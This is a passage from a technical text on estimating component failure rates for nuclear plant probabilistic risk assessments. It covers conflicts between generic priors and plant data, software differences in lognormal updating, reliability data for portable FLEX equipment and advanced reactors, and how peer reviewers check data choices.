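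Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the industry averages, also cautions that anyone who uses its distributions as priors should check them for consistency with the plant's data. *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, a textbook appendix that adapts the laboratory's 2020 figures, repeats this caution.

The test can also show whether one group of components belongs with the others. EPRI gives an example of a plant where seven systems contain the same kind of component. System 4 had six failures in 2,000 hours, while the other six systems together had four in 9,650. EPRI updated the generic prior, a gamma distribution with α = 1.5 and β = 1,160 hours, with the data from the other six systems. System 4's record had a probability of 0.0017 under this posterior and 0.065, just above the threshold, under the original generic prior. EPRI concluded that System 4 should have its own estimate, and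 that engineering arguments were needed to decide whether the generic prior was suitable for it.

EPRI miscalculated the two probabilities, and other analysts could easily repeat the mistake. It used an Excel function that drops the fraction from α, so 1.5 becomes 1 and 5.5 becomes 5. With the full α values, EPRI's formula gives 0.0024 and 0.127. The corrected values do not change the conclusions, but the generic prior is much less doubtful than the printed figure suggests. For a prior with α below 1, which is common for reliable equipment, the function cuts α to zero and returns an error.

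The test is much better at detecting optimistic priors than pessimistic ones. If the circulating water pumps never failed again after a refurbishment, they would have to run for nearly 1.9 million hours, or 213 pump-years, before a record of no failures had a probability below 0.05 under the generic prior. A plant could therefore go decades without the test showing that its generic value is far too high.

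### A relief valve with five failures

EPRI's clearest case of conflict between the prior and the data involves relief valves that open when they should stay closed. The generic prior is a gamma distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 2,896,627 hours, which has a mean of 0.12 failures per million hours. The observed record has five failures in 913,133 hours, or 5.5 per million, which is 45 times the prior mean and ten times the prior's 95th percentile.

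According to the prior, the expected number of failures in this period is 0.11. The probabilities of each outcome are:

| Failures in 913,133 hours | Probability under the prior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.0005 |
| 5 or more | 0.00012 |

Even two failures would have been enough to fail the test at the 0.05 level. The probability of five or more failures was about 1 in 8,000.

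The usual updating formula still gives a posterior, with α = 5.35 and β = 3,809,760 hours. Its mean is 1.4 failures per million hours, and its 90% interval runs from 0.58 to 2.5, which excludes both the generic mean of 0.12 and the observed rate of 5.5. Five failures were extremely unlikely if these valves belong to the industry population. If they don't, the prior is irrelevant and the true rate is probably much higher than 1.4. The posterior mean fits neither explanation well, but an analyst who saw only the narrow interval would not know this.

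Such a disagreement matters less if the prior is weak. In another EPRI example, a motor-driven pump had 35 failures in 456,567 hours, almost four times the rate in the prior. The prior's β is only 17,805 hours, so the plant's record gets 96% of the weight and the posterior mean is close to the observed rate. The probability of 35 or more failures under this prior is about 6%, just above the test's cutoff for a conflict. EPRI still questioned whether to combine the data, because a plot of the two distributions showed little overlap. It suggested looking for early failures of new equipment or an unusual operating environment.

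For the relief valves, the prior has a weight of 76%, and the analyst can't leave the matter there. EPRI says that the analyst must investigate whether the two sets of data describe the same population, and may have to choose between the estimates instead of combining them. A sensible order is to begin with errors that would make the conflict disappear:

1. **Check the entries.** A misplaced decimal point in the running hours, or a count of demands in place of hours, could produce a conflict of this size.
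2. **Compare the definitions.** The plant's staff may have counted small leaks as openings, or included faults in a control circuit that the generic source assigns to another component.
3. **Put the failures on a timeline.** If all five happened on one day because of the same faulty signal, they count as one failure for the update. The probability of at least one failure is 9%, and the posterior mean is 0.35 per million hours.
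4. **Look for a physical difference.** The valves may have a different design, operate at a higher temperature, or have come from a bad batch. If one valve accounts for all five failures, it may need a separate estimate.
5. **Calculate the effect on the risk.** Suppose that spurious openings contribute 1% of the core damage frequency at the generic rate. Raising the rate to 1.4 per million hours would increase the core damage frequency by 11%. Raising it to 6 would increase it by 49%.

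If the analyst finds that the valves really are different, the generic prior does not represent them, and a Jeffreys prior is defensible because five failures are enough to give a usable estimate. For a rate, the Jeffreys prior has α = 0.5 and β = 0, so the posterior mean is 5.5 / 913,133, or 6.0 per million hours, with a 90% interval from 2.5 to 10.8. This interval barely overlaps the one from the ordinary update.

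Youngblood also describes a prior that mixes one distribution for good performance with one for degraded performance. He illustrates the reason for it with an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which someone guesses every card correctly in a test of extrasensory perception. If the analyst allows only two hypotheses, psychic powers and chance, the data favour psychic powers. Jaynes added a third hypothesis, that the person is cheating, which explains the result better. Similarly, the industry prior for the relief valve gives almost no probability to the hypothesis that something is wrong with these valves.

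Using a mixture as the prior can change the estimate greatly. Suppose the prior gives 99% of its weight to the generic distribution and 1% to a distribution for degraded valves, with an invented mean of 5 per million hours (α = 2, β = 400,000 hours). After five failures, the probability that the valves are degraded rises to 90%, and the posterior mean is 5.0 per million hours. If the degraded-valve distribution starts with a weight of 0.1% instead, the probability rises to 48% and the posterior mean is 3.3 per million hours.

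| Treatment of the relief valve data | Mean, per million hours |
|---|---|
| Generic prior alone | 0.12 |
| Update, counting the failures as one event | 0.35 |
| Ordinary update with five failures | 1.4 |
| Mixture prior, 0.1% degraded | 3.3 |
| Mixture prior, 1% degraded | 5.0 |
| Jeffreys prior with five failures | 6.0 |

An analyst who designs the mixture's degraded distribution after seeing five failures can obtain almost any result between 1.4 and 6. To fit DA-D1, the mixture should represent real variability in industry data. Without evidence of that variability, such as a known share of plants that have had trouble with such valves, the 1% is a guess.

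### Why the test cannot settle the matter

A low probability shows that the prior and the record fit badly together, but it can't show which of the explanations above is right, because the test uses no information about valve designs, control circuits or the quality of the logbook. The poor fit could also be due to chance. An analyst who tests 100 types of component at the 0.05 level should expect up to five false alarms even if every prior is right. A result as extreme as the relief valve's 0.00012 would occur by chance in only about 1% of such sets, so chance is a poor explanation here, though it would be a reasonable one for a result of 0.03.

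A result above 0.05 doesn't prove that the prior fits, either. Short records rarely fail the test, because almost any outcome over a small number of hours is compatible with the prior. EPRI notes that some analysts keep the data together if the inconsistency rests on a single failure, because they consider that too uncertain to act on. However, very sparse data may contain only one failure.

Engineering knowledge can therefore outweigh a statistical result in either direction. EPRI cites an NRC study of steam generator tube ruptures, which found no statistically significant decline in their frequency. Three ruptures occurred from 1987 to 1993 and none in the following four years. The study still suggested that better inspections and water chemistry might explain the absence of recent ruptures. It calculated that if no more ruptures occurred, the trend would become statistically significant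 only in 2001.

Relying on such arguments is risky because, as EPRI admits, justifications are easy to find in hindsight. A plant has an incentive to conclude that its failures were unrepresentative and its clean records were typical. One safeguard is to apply the same scrutiny to components that did unexpectedly well. Another is to report the result with and without the disputed data, so that readers can see how much the argument affects it. EPRI advises against excluding data from a small record without a strong qualitative reason, because each exclusion can change the result a lot.

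### When two programs give different answers

Prior-data conflict also makes the result more dependent on software. Many older generic sources describe a failure rate with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. They give the distribution's mean and error factor (the 95th percentile divided by the median). A lognormal prior isn't conjugate, so the posterior has no simple formula and programs have to approximate it.

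*Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions* (Lin and Johnson, 2016) compares two approximations. The RISKMAN program divides the lognormal distribution into bins, for example 100, and updates the probability of each. EPRI's CAFTA program replaces the lognormal distribution with a gamma or beta distribution that has the same mean and variance, then applies the conjugate formula. In one example, gas turbines had run for 493 hours without a failure. From the same prior and data, the binning method gave a posterior mean of 1.25 failures per 1,000 hours, and the conversion gave 0.26.

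Lin and Johnson then varied the data systematically, with a prior mean of 10 per million hours and an error factor of 10. These are some of their cases:

| Plant data | Mean with bins, per million hours | Mean with conversion, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 1,000 hours | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 0 failures in 100,000 hours | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 failures in 1 million hours | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 2 failures in 10 hours | 226 | 132 |
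| 2 failures in 1 million hours | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 failures in 1 billion hours | 0.035 | 0.002 |

The methods give similar results when the data lie near the middle of the prior, but the results differ more as the data move into its tails. With no failures in a million hours, the mean from the bins is more than five times the mean from the conversion.

The conversion is the cause in that case. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as this lognormal has an α of only 0.16 and a β of about 16,400 hours. A million hours of plant data far outweigh this prior, and the mean falls almost in inverse proportion to the running time. The lognormal gives much less probability to very low rates, so its posterior mean falls more slowly. Integrating the lognormal prior directly gives a posterior mean of about 0.9 per million hours, which agrees with the result from the bins.

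In the most extreme cases, the bins are inaccurate too. Lin and Johnson obtained the same mean, 0.035 per million hours, whether the plant had zero, one or two failures in a billion hours, because RISKMAN can't produce a value below its lowest bin. Direct integration for two failures gives about 0.005 per million hours, so the binned result is several times too high and the conversion gives less than half the correct value.

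Lin and Johnson found that neither program gave users enough warning when the data and the prior were incompatible. CAFTA returned a posterior without plotting the distributions. RISKMAN plotted them, but the plot might not show that the data lay beyond the last bin. Lin and Johnson recommended that every Bayesian updating program include diagnostics that alert the user to such incompatibility.

EPRI had described a related fault in CAFTA three years earlier. If the prior is lognormal and nothing has failed, the program changes the mean but leaves the error factor unchanged, which can make the posterior too narrow or skewed. EPRI advises entering a gamma prior, or keeping the lognormal and assuming a fraction of a failure, such as a half or a third, which biases the estimate high.

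Analysts can avoid some of these problems by using a published gamma or beta distribution directly. The NRC's report on industry averages lists the α and β of each distribution alongside its mean and error factor. EPRI found that analysts sometimes enter the mean and error factor as a lognormal prior, which the program then converts into a gamma or beta distribution. The converted prior can have a much smaller α than the published one. It then carries less weight than the industry data justify, and a plant record with no failures can lower the estimate much too far.

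## Equipment and plants without a relevant history

Bayesian updating needs a prior and a plant record. DA-D2 applies when an analyst has neither plant-specific data nor a generic estimate for a parameter, as may happen with new types of equipment. DA-D8 applies when a change in design or operating practice, such as rebuilding a system, makes old data unrepresentative, even if the plant has a long record.

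### What DA-D2 and DA-D8 require

In paraphrase, an analyst who follows the 2009 edition takes these steps:

1. If a change at the plant means that old data no longer represent current performance, limit the use of those data (DA-D8).
2. If generic estimates exist for the new equipment or practice, start from them. For significant basic events, update them with the plant's new data as these accumulate (DA-D8).
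3. If the change is so unusual that no generic estimates exist, and the plant has little experience since, work out how the change would have affected past failures. Keep the part of the record that still applies (DA-D8).
4. If a parameter has neither plant data nor a generic estimate, use data for the most similar equipment available and adjust for differences (DA-D2).
5. As an alternative to step 4, use expert judgement and document the reasons for the value (DA-D2).

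Step 3 relies heavily on the analyst's judgment. Suppose a pump failed to start 6 times in 600 demands, 4 of them because a relay stuck. The plant then installed a relay of its own design, and the pump has started in all 60 demands since. If the new relay would have prevented all four relay failures, the analyst counts 2 failures in 660 demands, or 3.0 per 1,000. If it would have prevented only two, the count is 4 failures, or 6.1 per 1,000. The 60 new demands are too few to show which estimate is right, because even at the old rate of 1 in 100 the pump had a 55% chance of getting through them without a failure. The new relay may also fail in ways the old one never did, which the old record can't show.

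Under DA-D2, the analyst may use either data on similar equipment or expert judgement. The data are easier to check, since a reviewer can look up the original count and dispute the adjustment.

### When the number comes from experts

Section 1-4 of the standard includes rules for PRA teams that consult outside experts. In the 2009 edition, the team must define the technical issue and the information it wants, and tell the experts how it will use their answers. It must consult outside experts if nobody in the team or its organisation has the necessary expertise. The standard also recommends outside experts in other cases, such as when specialists interpret the same experimental data differently, when the problem has competing models, or when the uncertainty is large and matters to the result.

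The team then chooses a procedure that suits the importance and complexity of the issue. One person or group may collect and integrate the opinions, or a panel may evaluate the evidence with a facilitator. The aim is a distribution that represents the views of the wider technical community. Suppose three experts put a failure probability at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 in 1,000 and the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, so the choice of average alone changes the estimate almost fourfold. A distribution that covers the whole range shows how much the experts disagree.

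These rules don't cover the PRA team's own judgement. Under DA-D2, a team with the necessary expertise can set a parameter itself and only has to document why it chose the value. A value from a single analyst may therefore be subject to far fewer procedural requirements than one from a panel.

### Portable equipment after Fukushima

In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered U.S. plants to prepare for external events beyond their design basis. Operators bought portable generators, pumps and air compressors for what the industry calls FLEX strategies, meant to maintain key safety functions if a plant loses AC power and its normal source of cooling water for a long time. Operators also wanted to credit the equipment in their PRAs, which would lower the calculated risk, but hardly anyone had failure rates for it. In 2017 slides on the NRC website, EPRI described the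 industry data as "extremely limited".

An industry white paper proposed assuming a failure probability of 0.1 for each available train of equipment and another 0.1 for human error. In December 2015 comments, NRC staff objected that no analysis or data supported the human-error figure. They also thought the paper did not adequately justify its data analysis, even for applications with a more limited scope.

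Plants that modelled the equipment used their own records, which contained few demands. A plant that tests two generators every six months for three years accumulates 14 demands, counting the first test of each. With a Jeffreys prior, the estimated probability of failing to start is 3.3% with no failures and 10% after one failure.

The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group therefore pooled the industry's records. In the draft, its analysts divided the equipment into 16 categories, each with a probability of failing to start and a rate of failing while running. Eleven of these 32 parameters had data from fewer than 50 demands or 100 running hours. The analysts filled the gaps by using failure rates for permanently installed equipment, adjusted by engineering judgement, as priors. This is close to the similar-equipment option in DA-D2.

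NRC staff audited the draft in spring 2020, and Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the borrowed priors for the NRC. Montecalvo (2020), in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, reports that the method relied heavily on engineering judgement and that its results might contain errors. The auditors also asked for an explicit definition of failure and questioned whether the equipment had been under load during its test runs.

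The draft's results show that a failure rate borrowed from installed equipment can be far too low for portable equipment. Portable diesel generators failed to start about 3 times as often as similar installed equipment, and failed while running about 5 times as often. For motor-driven positive displacement pumps, the ratios were 8.7 and 80. An analyst who had copied the installed pump's rate of failure while running, or multiplied it by the factor of 5 from the generators, would have greatly underestimated the portable pump's rate.

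After the audit, the owners' group merged the 16 categories into five. Each then had at least 50 demands and 50 running hours, the minimum in the final report, so the analysts no longer needed borrowed priors. The table shows the results from *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022), which covers 99 plants up to about 2019. The last column applies the constant-rate formula, 1 − e^(−24λ), to the hourly rates.

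| Portable equipment | Failures to start / demands | Estimated probability per start | Failures to run / hours | Estimated rate per hour | Probability of failing within 24 hours of a successful start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 67 / 1,549 | 4.4% | 9 / 937 | 0.010 | 22% |
| Combustion turbine generators | 7 / 226 | 3.3% | 2 / 134 | 0.019 | 36% |
| Diesel-driven pumps | 75 / 2,236 | 3.4% | 16 / 1,065 | 0.015 | 31% |
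| Motor-driven positive displacement pumps | 3 / 475 | 0.7% | 3 / 224 | 0.016 | 31% |
| Air compressors | 6 / 263 | 2.5% | 4 / 160 | 0.028 | 49% |

The demands and hours are partly estimates. Plants mostly reported the date of the first maintenance test and the interval between tests, and the analysts calculated the number of demands from these. If a plant gave no running hours, the analysts assumed half an hour for each test done more than once a year and an hour for each less frequent test. They then raised each component's running hours by 10% to allow for occasional longer runs.

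The 24-hour probabilities are much less certain than the probabilities of failing to start. The diesel generators ran for an average of only 36 minutes per demand, so the calculation extends their record to runs 40 times as long, on the assumption that a generator is as likely to fail in its twentieth hour as in its first. If all nine running failures came from faults that show up only in the first hour, such as a loose hose, the probability of failing in a 24-hour run would be closer to 9 in 1,482 successful starts, or 0.6%. The data are not enough to tell whether 0.6% or 22% is nearer the truth. A few 24-hour tests would help more than many more short ones.

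Linthicum and Powell, in *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, also give 24-hour probabilities, but calculate them by multiplying the hourly rate by 24. For air compressors this produces 68% instead of 49%. The method is accurate enough for small probabilities, but at a higher rate it would give a probability above 1. Linthicum and Powell describe the running failure rates as higher than expected, and hope they will fall as plants correct early faults and collect more data.

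Merging the categories also hid some differences. High-pressure, low-flow diesel-driven centrifugal pumps failed to start 11 times in 134 demands, or 8.2%, while the medium- and low-pressure pumps with medium to low flow failed 20 times in 1,012, or 2.0%. The merged estimate for all diesel-driven pumps is 3.4%. If that were the true probability for the high-pressure pumps, 11 or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time. These pumps have enough demands for a separate estimate of failure to start. Degonish says the data were too sparse to divide the groups further, which is true of the failures to run. Analysts at a plant that relies on a high-pressure diesel-driven pump should check the subgroup data before using the merged estimate.

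The estimates are intended as priors that each plant updates with its own record. But for diesel generators failing to start, the published distribution counts as much as data from 1,550 demands. A plant with 4 failures in 20 demands would raise its estimate only from 4.35% to 4.55%, even though a record that bad had a probability of only about 1% under the prior. The distribution is this narrow because the analysts pooled all plants as if they shared one failure probability, so it reflects uncertainty about the industry average but not differences between plants. Their statistical tests did not establish a difference between plants, but most plants had too few failures for the tests to detect one.

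For running failures of diesel generators, the analysts instead estimated how the rate varies between plants. The resulting prior has only as much weight as 83 hours of running data, so one failure in 10 hours at a plant would double its estimate from 0.010 to 0.020 per hour.

Linthicum and Powell note that some plants keep a charger connected to the starter batteries, so a failure caused by a dead battery elsewhere may not be relevant to them. The equipment at two national response centres had been modified for air transport, and the owners' group's analysts lacked the time and resources to find out whether the modifications affected reliability. They left this equipment out until they could check, although including it would have given them a much larger data set.

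The published figures cover only individual failures to start and run. For two portable generators that back each other up, the analyst also needs a common-cause estimate and still has to take it from data on other equipment.

### Plants that have not yet operated

A reactor that has not been built has no maintenance records, but U.S. regulations still require its developer to describe a PRA when applying for design certification, the NRC's approval of a standard design. An applicant for a combined licence must describe a PRA of the actual plant. If the plant uses a certified design, the applicant updates the design's PRA with information about the site and any departures from the design.

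ASME and ANS wrote the 2009 edition of their PRA standard for operating reactors. The NRC says some of the standard's supporting requirements don't apply to design certification and combined license applications or can't be achieved as written, and others need clarification. In November 2016, it supplemented them with interim staff guidance, DC/COL-ISG-028. The NRC also warns that it may review a PRA for these applications in more depth than one for an operating plant.

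An unbuilt plant has none of the plant-specific evidence that DA-D1 calls for at Category II. The analyst has to use the generic distribution as the estimate for an ordinary pump, and similar equipment or expert judgement under DA-D2 for a novel component. The analyst also can't check for prior-data conflict, so has to justify each generic source with engineering arguments about design and service conditions.

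This dependence continues long after the plant starts up. The industry prior for EPRI's circulating water pumps carried as much weight as about 395 demands. A new plant that tests one such pump monthly would need 33 years to accumulate that many demands, or about eight years if it pools data from four identical pumps.

### Reactors with a different coolant

Developers of water-cooled reactors can draw on decades of experience with similar equipment. This is much harder for developers of reactors cooled by sodium, molten salt or gas. Vaddi and Yigitoglu (2026), in *Advanced Reactor Risk-Informed Licensing*, count 68 such designs in an international database and note that no commercial-scale fleet of them has operated in the United States. American experience comes largely from test reactors, such as the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran from 1965 to 1969.

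The 2021 ASME/ANS standard for non-light-water reactors, RA-S-1.4, allows for this shortage. As Vaddi and Yigitoglu describe, DA-C1 and DA-C2 let analysts use any relevant experience from other facilities if they justify it. The analysts then update the estimates with plant-specific data as these become available. They must give a mean and a probability distribution for the uncertainty for significant events, and a point estimate and a range for the others. Under DA-C25, analysts must confirm that a generic estimate is relevant before reusing it in another operating state, such as shutdown, but the standard does not specify how.

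Regulatory Guide 1.247, in which the NRC endorses RA-S-1.4 with exceptions, covers applications for construction permits and operating licences as well as the design approvals and combined licences described above. NEI's *Follow Up on Comments Regarding Trial Use Regulatory Guide 1.247* (2024), a letter from the nuclear industry's trade association, refers to an NRC plan to finalise the guide in 2025 and 2026. Instead, the NRC reissued it as Revision 1 for a further three years of trial use, to resolve the remaining technical issues by testing it on actual applications. Comments on Revision 1 are open until 19 October 2026. After the trial, the NRC plans to publish a draft for another round of comments, so on this schedule a final guide is unlikely before late 2029.

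Argonne National Laboratory and GE Hitachi developed a more explicit way to judge relevance, known as a relevancy test. Grabaskas, Brunett and Bucknor (2016), in *A Methodology for the Development of a Reliability Database*, compare the component in the PRA with the component in the data source on three properties:

- its function
- the ways in which it can fail
- its environment and boundary conditions

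The test grades past data as having no, partial or full relevance. Data on an electrical breaker in an ordinary switchgear room might meet all three criteria. A water pump has the same function as a sodium pump, and both can stop running, but their environments are quite different, so the water pump's data are at most partially relevant. Some failures, such as salt freezing in a pipe or sodium aerosol settling on a valve stem, have no counterpart in water-cooled plants. Grabaskas and colleagues applied the test to the intermediate heat exchanger of a sodium-cooled reactor, using several sources. Where past data are insufficient, their method combines them with expert judgement or a separate reliability analysis.

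Vaddi and Yigitoglu trace the test to a 2008 paper by P. Saignes on a gas-cooled fast reactor. Saignes took failure rates for identical and similar components from 14 databases and corrected them with error factors. For entirely new components, he set "challenging" target values. A target is a requirement for the designer and is not evidence that the component will meet it. An analyst who uses a target value in a PRA should say so and recalculate the risk with a worse value.

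Vaddi and Yigitoglu propose a broader assessment based on 12 characteristics. Eleven describe the data source, including its purpose, its age, who collected the data, and how many components it covers. The twelfth is how well the data can be extrapolated to a particular reactor. Vaddi and Yigitoglu also separate failure rates from descriptions of what failed and why, because the descriptions transfer more easily between designs.

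A small molten-salt loop at the University of New Mexico, for example, leaked three times because of an undersized gasket, an insufficiently tightened fitting and improperly loaded salt. A designer can learn from all three leaks, but a failure rate calculated from them would mostly measure how the researchers assembled and ran one small experiment.

For extrapolation, Vaddi and Yigitoglu use a similarity score, a weighted average over features such as coolant and temperature:

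S = Σ(wₖ × sₖ) / Σwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight that experts give to feature k. For a category such as coolant, sₖ is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. For a quantity such as temperature, it is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between source and target to a reference range. They compared two sources, the university loop and a database of records from the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, with Hermes, a salt-cooled reactor from Kairos Power.

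| Weights for coolant, chemistry control and temperature | Molten Salt Reactor Experiment | University loop |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The old reactor scores highest under every set of weights, but the loop's score ranges from 0.30 to 0.70. An average also lets a good match on one feature make up for a bad mismatch on another. Corrosion in fluoride salts depends strongly on chemistry control, for which the loop gets 0, so even a score of 0.70 doesn't justify using its data for a corrosion failure. The Argonne test is safer here if the analyst rejects any source that fails on a property.

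The loop's temperature score matches a calculation from its design range of 600–700 °C, but its shakedown run took place at 500 °C with a different salt. In the example, Hermes has a mean temperature of 700 °C and a reference range of 100 degrees, so the run's temperature similarity would be 1 − 200/100, or −1. Vaddi and Yigitoglu present the method as a way to select sources, not to correct failure rates, and have not yet settled the features and weights.

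Analysts still have to decide how much weight to give partially relevant data. One option is to divide both parameters of the prior by the same factor, which keeps the mean but widens the distribution. Suppose old sodium pumps failed 4 times in 200,000 hours. Starting from a Jeffreys prior, the result is a gamma distribution with α = 4.5, β = 200,000 hours and a mean of 22.5 failures per million hours. At a quarter of the weight, α is 1.125 and β is 50,000 hours.

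If a new plant's pumps then run for 80,000 hours without a failure, the posterior mean is 16.1 failures per million hours with the full-weight prior and 8.7 with the quarter-weight prior. After two failures in the same period, the means are 23.2 and 24.0. Discounting the old data nearly halves the estimate if the pumps have not failed, but barely changes it if they have failed twice. Analysts should set the discount before they see the new record, or they may be tempted to choose whichever weight gives the lower risk.

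## How peer reviewers check data choices

Peer reviewers judge whether an analyst has a good enough argument for picking a prior, discounting old data or excluding a failure, since an analyst can usually find some argument for doing so. They compare the PRA with each supporting requirement and write up the defects that the plant's operator has to resolve. The industry's procedure for these reviews is NEI 17-07. The NRC endorsed all of its second revision, issued in August 2019, as a way to meet the standard's peer review requirements.

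NRC staff disagreed with parts of the procedure while NEI was writing it. The NRC has published a December 2018 draft with the staff's often blunt comments in the margins. In August 2019, NEI told the NRC that it had not adopted a few of the comments as written. NEI kept revising the text until it was final, so some details of the draft may have changed.

### Who sits on the team

For a full review, NEI's draft recommends a team of five to eight people, led by someone with at least ten years of experience in nuclear PRA. The other members need at least three years in PRA or in the area they will review, and should have helped produce at least one PRA of the same type. The NRC also wants reviewers to have done the kind of work they are judging, not only reviewed it. For data analysis, that means someone who has sorted maintenance records into failures and non-failures and has chosen priors.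 A single technical element may be reviewed by one qualified expert, so one person can carry out a review limited to data analysis.

The NRC bars reviewers from any part of the PRA that they or their current immediate supervisor worked on or supervised. NEI's draft calls for a "reasonable and practicable interpretation" of independence because, it says, absolute independence is hard to combine with adequate expertise. The draft allows engineers from other plants owned by the same company to take part, as well as contractors doing other work for the operator. The operator approves every member of the team.

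An NRC working group noted that questions about reviewers' qualifications still came up occasionally after a review was complete, causing problems for both the agency and the operator. Under NEI's draft, the operator receives the reviewers' résumés before the team is final. One NRC commenter was skeptical, writing that in the few cases where someone had questioned a reviewer's qualifications, the résumé was simply updated.

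### From self-assessment to final report

The operator first grades its own PRA against each supporting requirement and lists the documents that justify each grade. Reviewers spend about a week reading this material and usually another week at the plant. They can ask in advance for particular data and plant records, and during the visit they can ask the operator's staff to rerun the model with different values. They brief the operator daily and present preliminary results before they leave. The operator then comments on a draft report before the whole review team signs the final version.

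The self-assessment is only a starting point, and reviewers may ask for any other document they need. Its quality still matters because the team has little time on site. An NRC commenter wrote that the few self-assessments the staff had seen gave only the operator's own grades.

To check one failure probability, a reviewer could start from the basic event in the model, look up its component boundary and generic source, read the maintenance records behind the failure count, and repeat the update. For example, EPRI's circulating water pumps started on all 80 demands. If the PRA uses 1.85 failures per 1,000 demands, the analyst updated the industry prior correctly. If it uses 2.23, the analyst skipped the update, and if it uses 6.2, the analyst used a Jeffreys prior. Repeating the update can't confirm that there were 80 demands and no failures, so the reviewer still needs the plant's records.

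Reviewers check the data choices behind only some of the estimates. NEI's draft describes peer review as "a sampling process, not an exhaustive quality assurance process" and quotes the standard, which does not require reviewers to assess every aspect of the PRA against every requirement. NRC staff objected repeatedly that this could let a team skip whole requirements. In its endorsement, the NRC clarified that reviewers must cover enough of the PRA to reach consensus on each applicable supporting requirement. NEI's draft similarly requires the team in a full review to either review each requirement or record why it does not apply.

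The team therefore looks at every requirement but not at every number. Suppose a PRA has 200 parameter estimates and reviewers trace a random 20 of them. If the analyst made the same mistake in all 200, reviewers can find it in the first one they trace. If only 10 of the estimates are wrong, the sample has a 34% chance of missing them all, and if only one is wrong, the chance is 90%. Reviewers can improve on this by tracing the estimates that matter most to the risk. But an estimate that is far too low can rank too low in Fussell-Vesely importance to be selected, for the reasons given earlier.

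The NRC also expects reviewers to judge whether assumptions are valid and appropriate, and to assess their effect on the results. For example, the owners' group that pooled data on portable equipment assumed that each frequent test ran for 30 minutes at plants that reported no running hours. If the tests lasted only 15 minutes, those plants' running hours would be half the estimate and a failure rate based on them would be about twice as high, so a reviewer should ask how long the tests last.

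### How a requirement gets its category

Reviewers give each supporting requirement a Capability Category or the grade "not met". They do not give an overall grade for data analysis or for the PRA.

Reviewers have difficulty grading a requirement that the analyst followed in most places but not all. Under the NRC's rule, the PRA meets the requirement if the analyst complied for most systems or parameter estimates and the exceptions are isolated mistakes, but not if the failure is systematic, such as defining no component boundaries at all. In both cases, the operator must correct the exceptions or show that they are irrelevant to the application, and document this.

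The grade depends on how many estimates are wrong and why, regardless of how much they matter. Suppose an analyst updated 57 of 60 significant failure rates with plant data and overlooked three. The PRA can still meet DA-D1 at Category II, even if the three include the emergency diesel generators and account for most of the risk. A reader couldn't learn this from the grade alone, so reviewers also need to describe the mistake in a finding.

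The team decides grades by consensus, which NEI's draft defined as majority agreement in one passage and unanimous agreement in another. A reviewer who disagrees can record a dissenting opinion, but the draft treated dissent as information for the operator rather than a finding, and described it as highly undesirable from the operator's point of view. An NRC commenter replied that failure to reach consensus should lead to some type of finding. That seems right for data analysis, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a prior fits the plant, and the NRC would want to know when they do.

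NRC staff also objected to letting the operator choose the category used for the review. Under the draft, if an operator asked for a review against Category I, reviewers did not have to write up requirements that the PRA met only at that level. A commenter recalled that, because of this practice in fire PRA reviews, the agency had to ask operators to list every requirement they had met only at Category I.

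### Findings and suggestions

Reviewers record each problem on a form called a "fact and observation", with the requirement concerned and a proposed solution. A finding is a problem that the operator must address to make the PRA technically adequate, to correct an error significant to the risk, or to make the process for updating the model work. A suggestion is an improvement that the operator can ignore without appreciably affecting the results. For example, using the wrong number of demands for an important pump should lead to a finding, while advice to replace one accepted common-cause model with a more widely used one is a suggestion.

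Reviewers are expected to write a finding for every requirement that the PRA does not meet. If the PRA reaches Category I when the target is Category II, they write either a finding or a suggestion. They can also write a finding for an isolated mistake, such as the three overlooked failure rates, when the PRA meets the requirement. Whether an issue is a finding or a suggestion affects what the regulator examines, because NRC staff concentrate on the areas that peer reviewers identified as concerns.

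### Four data problems from real reviews

Peer review reports generally belong to the operator and are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to learn what reviewers find. In 2013, EPRI published several problems found in reviews of internal events PRAs, along with its own recommendations. It did not name the plants or say how the problems affected their core damage frequencies.

| Requirement cited | Problem | EPRI's recommendation |
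|---|---|---|
| DA-D1 | The analyst did no Bayesian update for components without failures | Update them unless there is a good justification for not doing so |
| DA-A4 (probably a misprint for DA-D4) | After one failure, a posterior mean lay outside the prior's uncertainty bounds, and nobody discussed the inconsistency | Check the posterior, test the conflict if necessary, and weigh the statistics against engineering arguments |
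| IE-D3 | The analyst gave no basis for the uncertainty distributions of initiating events, or for converting them to lognormal ones | Choose a suitable type of distribution and check that its bounds and shape are reasonable |
| None | The plant's record overlapped with the generic data | Usually ignore the overlap, unless the generic data are sparse or come mostly from the same plant |

Skipping the update when the plant had a clean record made the plant look worse than it was. If a record with no failures would halve the mean failure probability of each of two pumps that fail independently, skipping the update makes the probability that both fail four times too high. EPRI was slightly more lenient than the reviewers because it allowed plants to skip the update when their record would barely change the estimate.

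The reviewers were right to ask for a reason for the conversion to lognormal distributions. The analyst's only stated reason was to make the Bayesian update easier, but lognormal priors make it harder. For reliable equipment with a long record without failures, Lin and Johnson's comparison showed that the choice of distribution can change the posterior mean more than fivefold. EPRI says that no data support one type over another and that the shape is not critical in most applications, which is too reassuring for such equipment.

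If a generic database already includes a plant's record, updating the generic estimate with that record counts it twice. Suppose a small database contains two failures in 100,000 hours, including one failure in 60,000 hours at the plant. With a Jeffreys prior, the pooled data give a mean of 25 failures per million hours. If the analyst then updates this with the plant's record, the mean falls to 21.9, and the standard deviation falls from 63% to 53% of the mean, although there is no new evidence. If the database instead contained 200 failures in 10 million hours, the same mistake would change the mean by only about 0.1%.

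### Documenting the reasons for a prior

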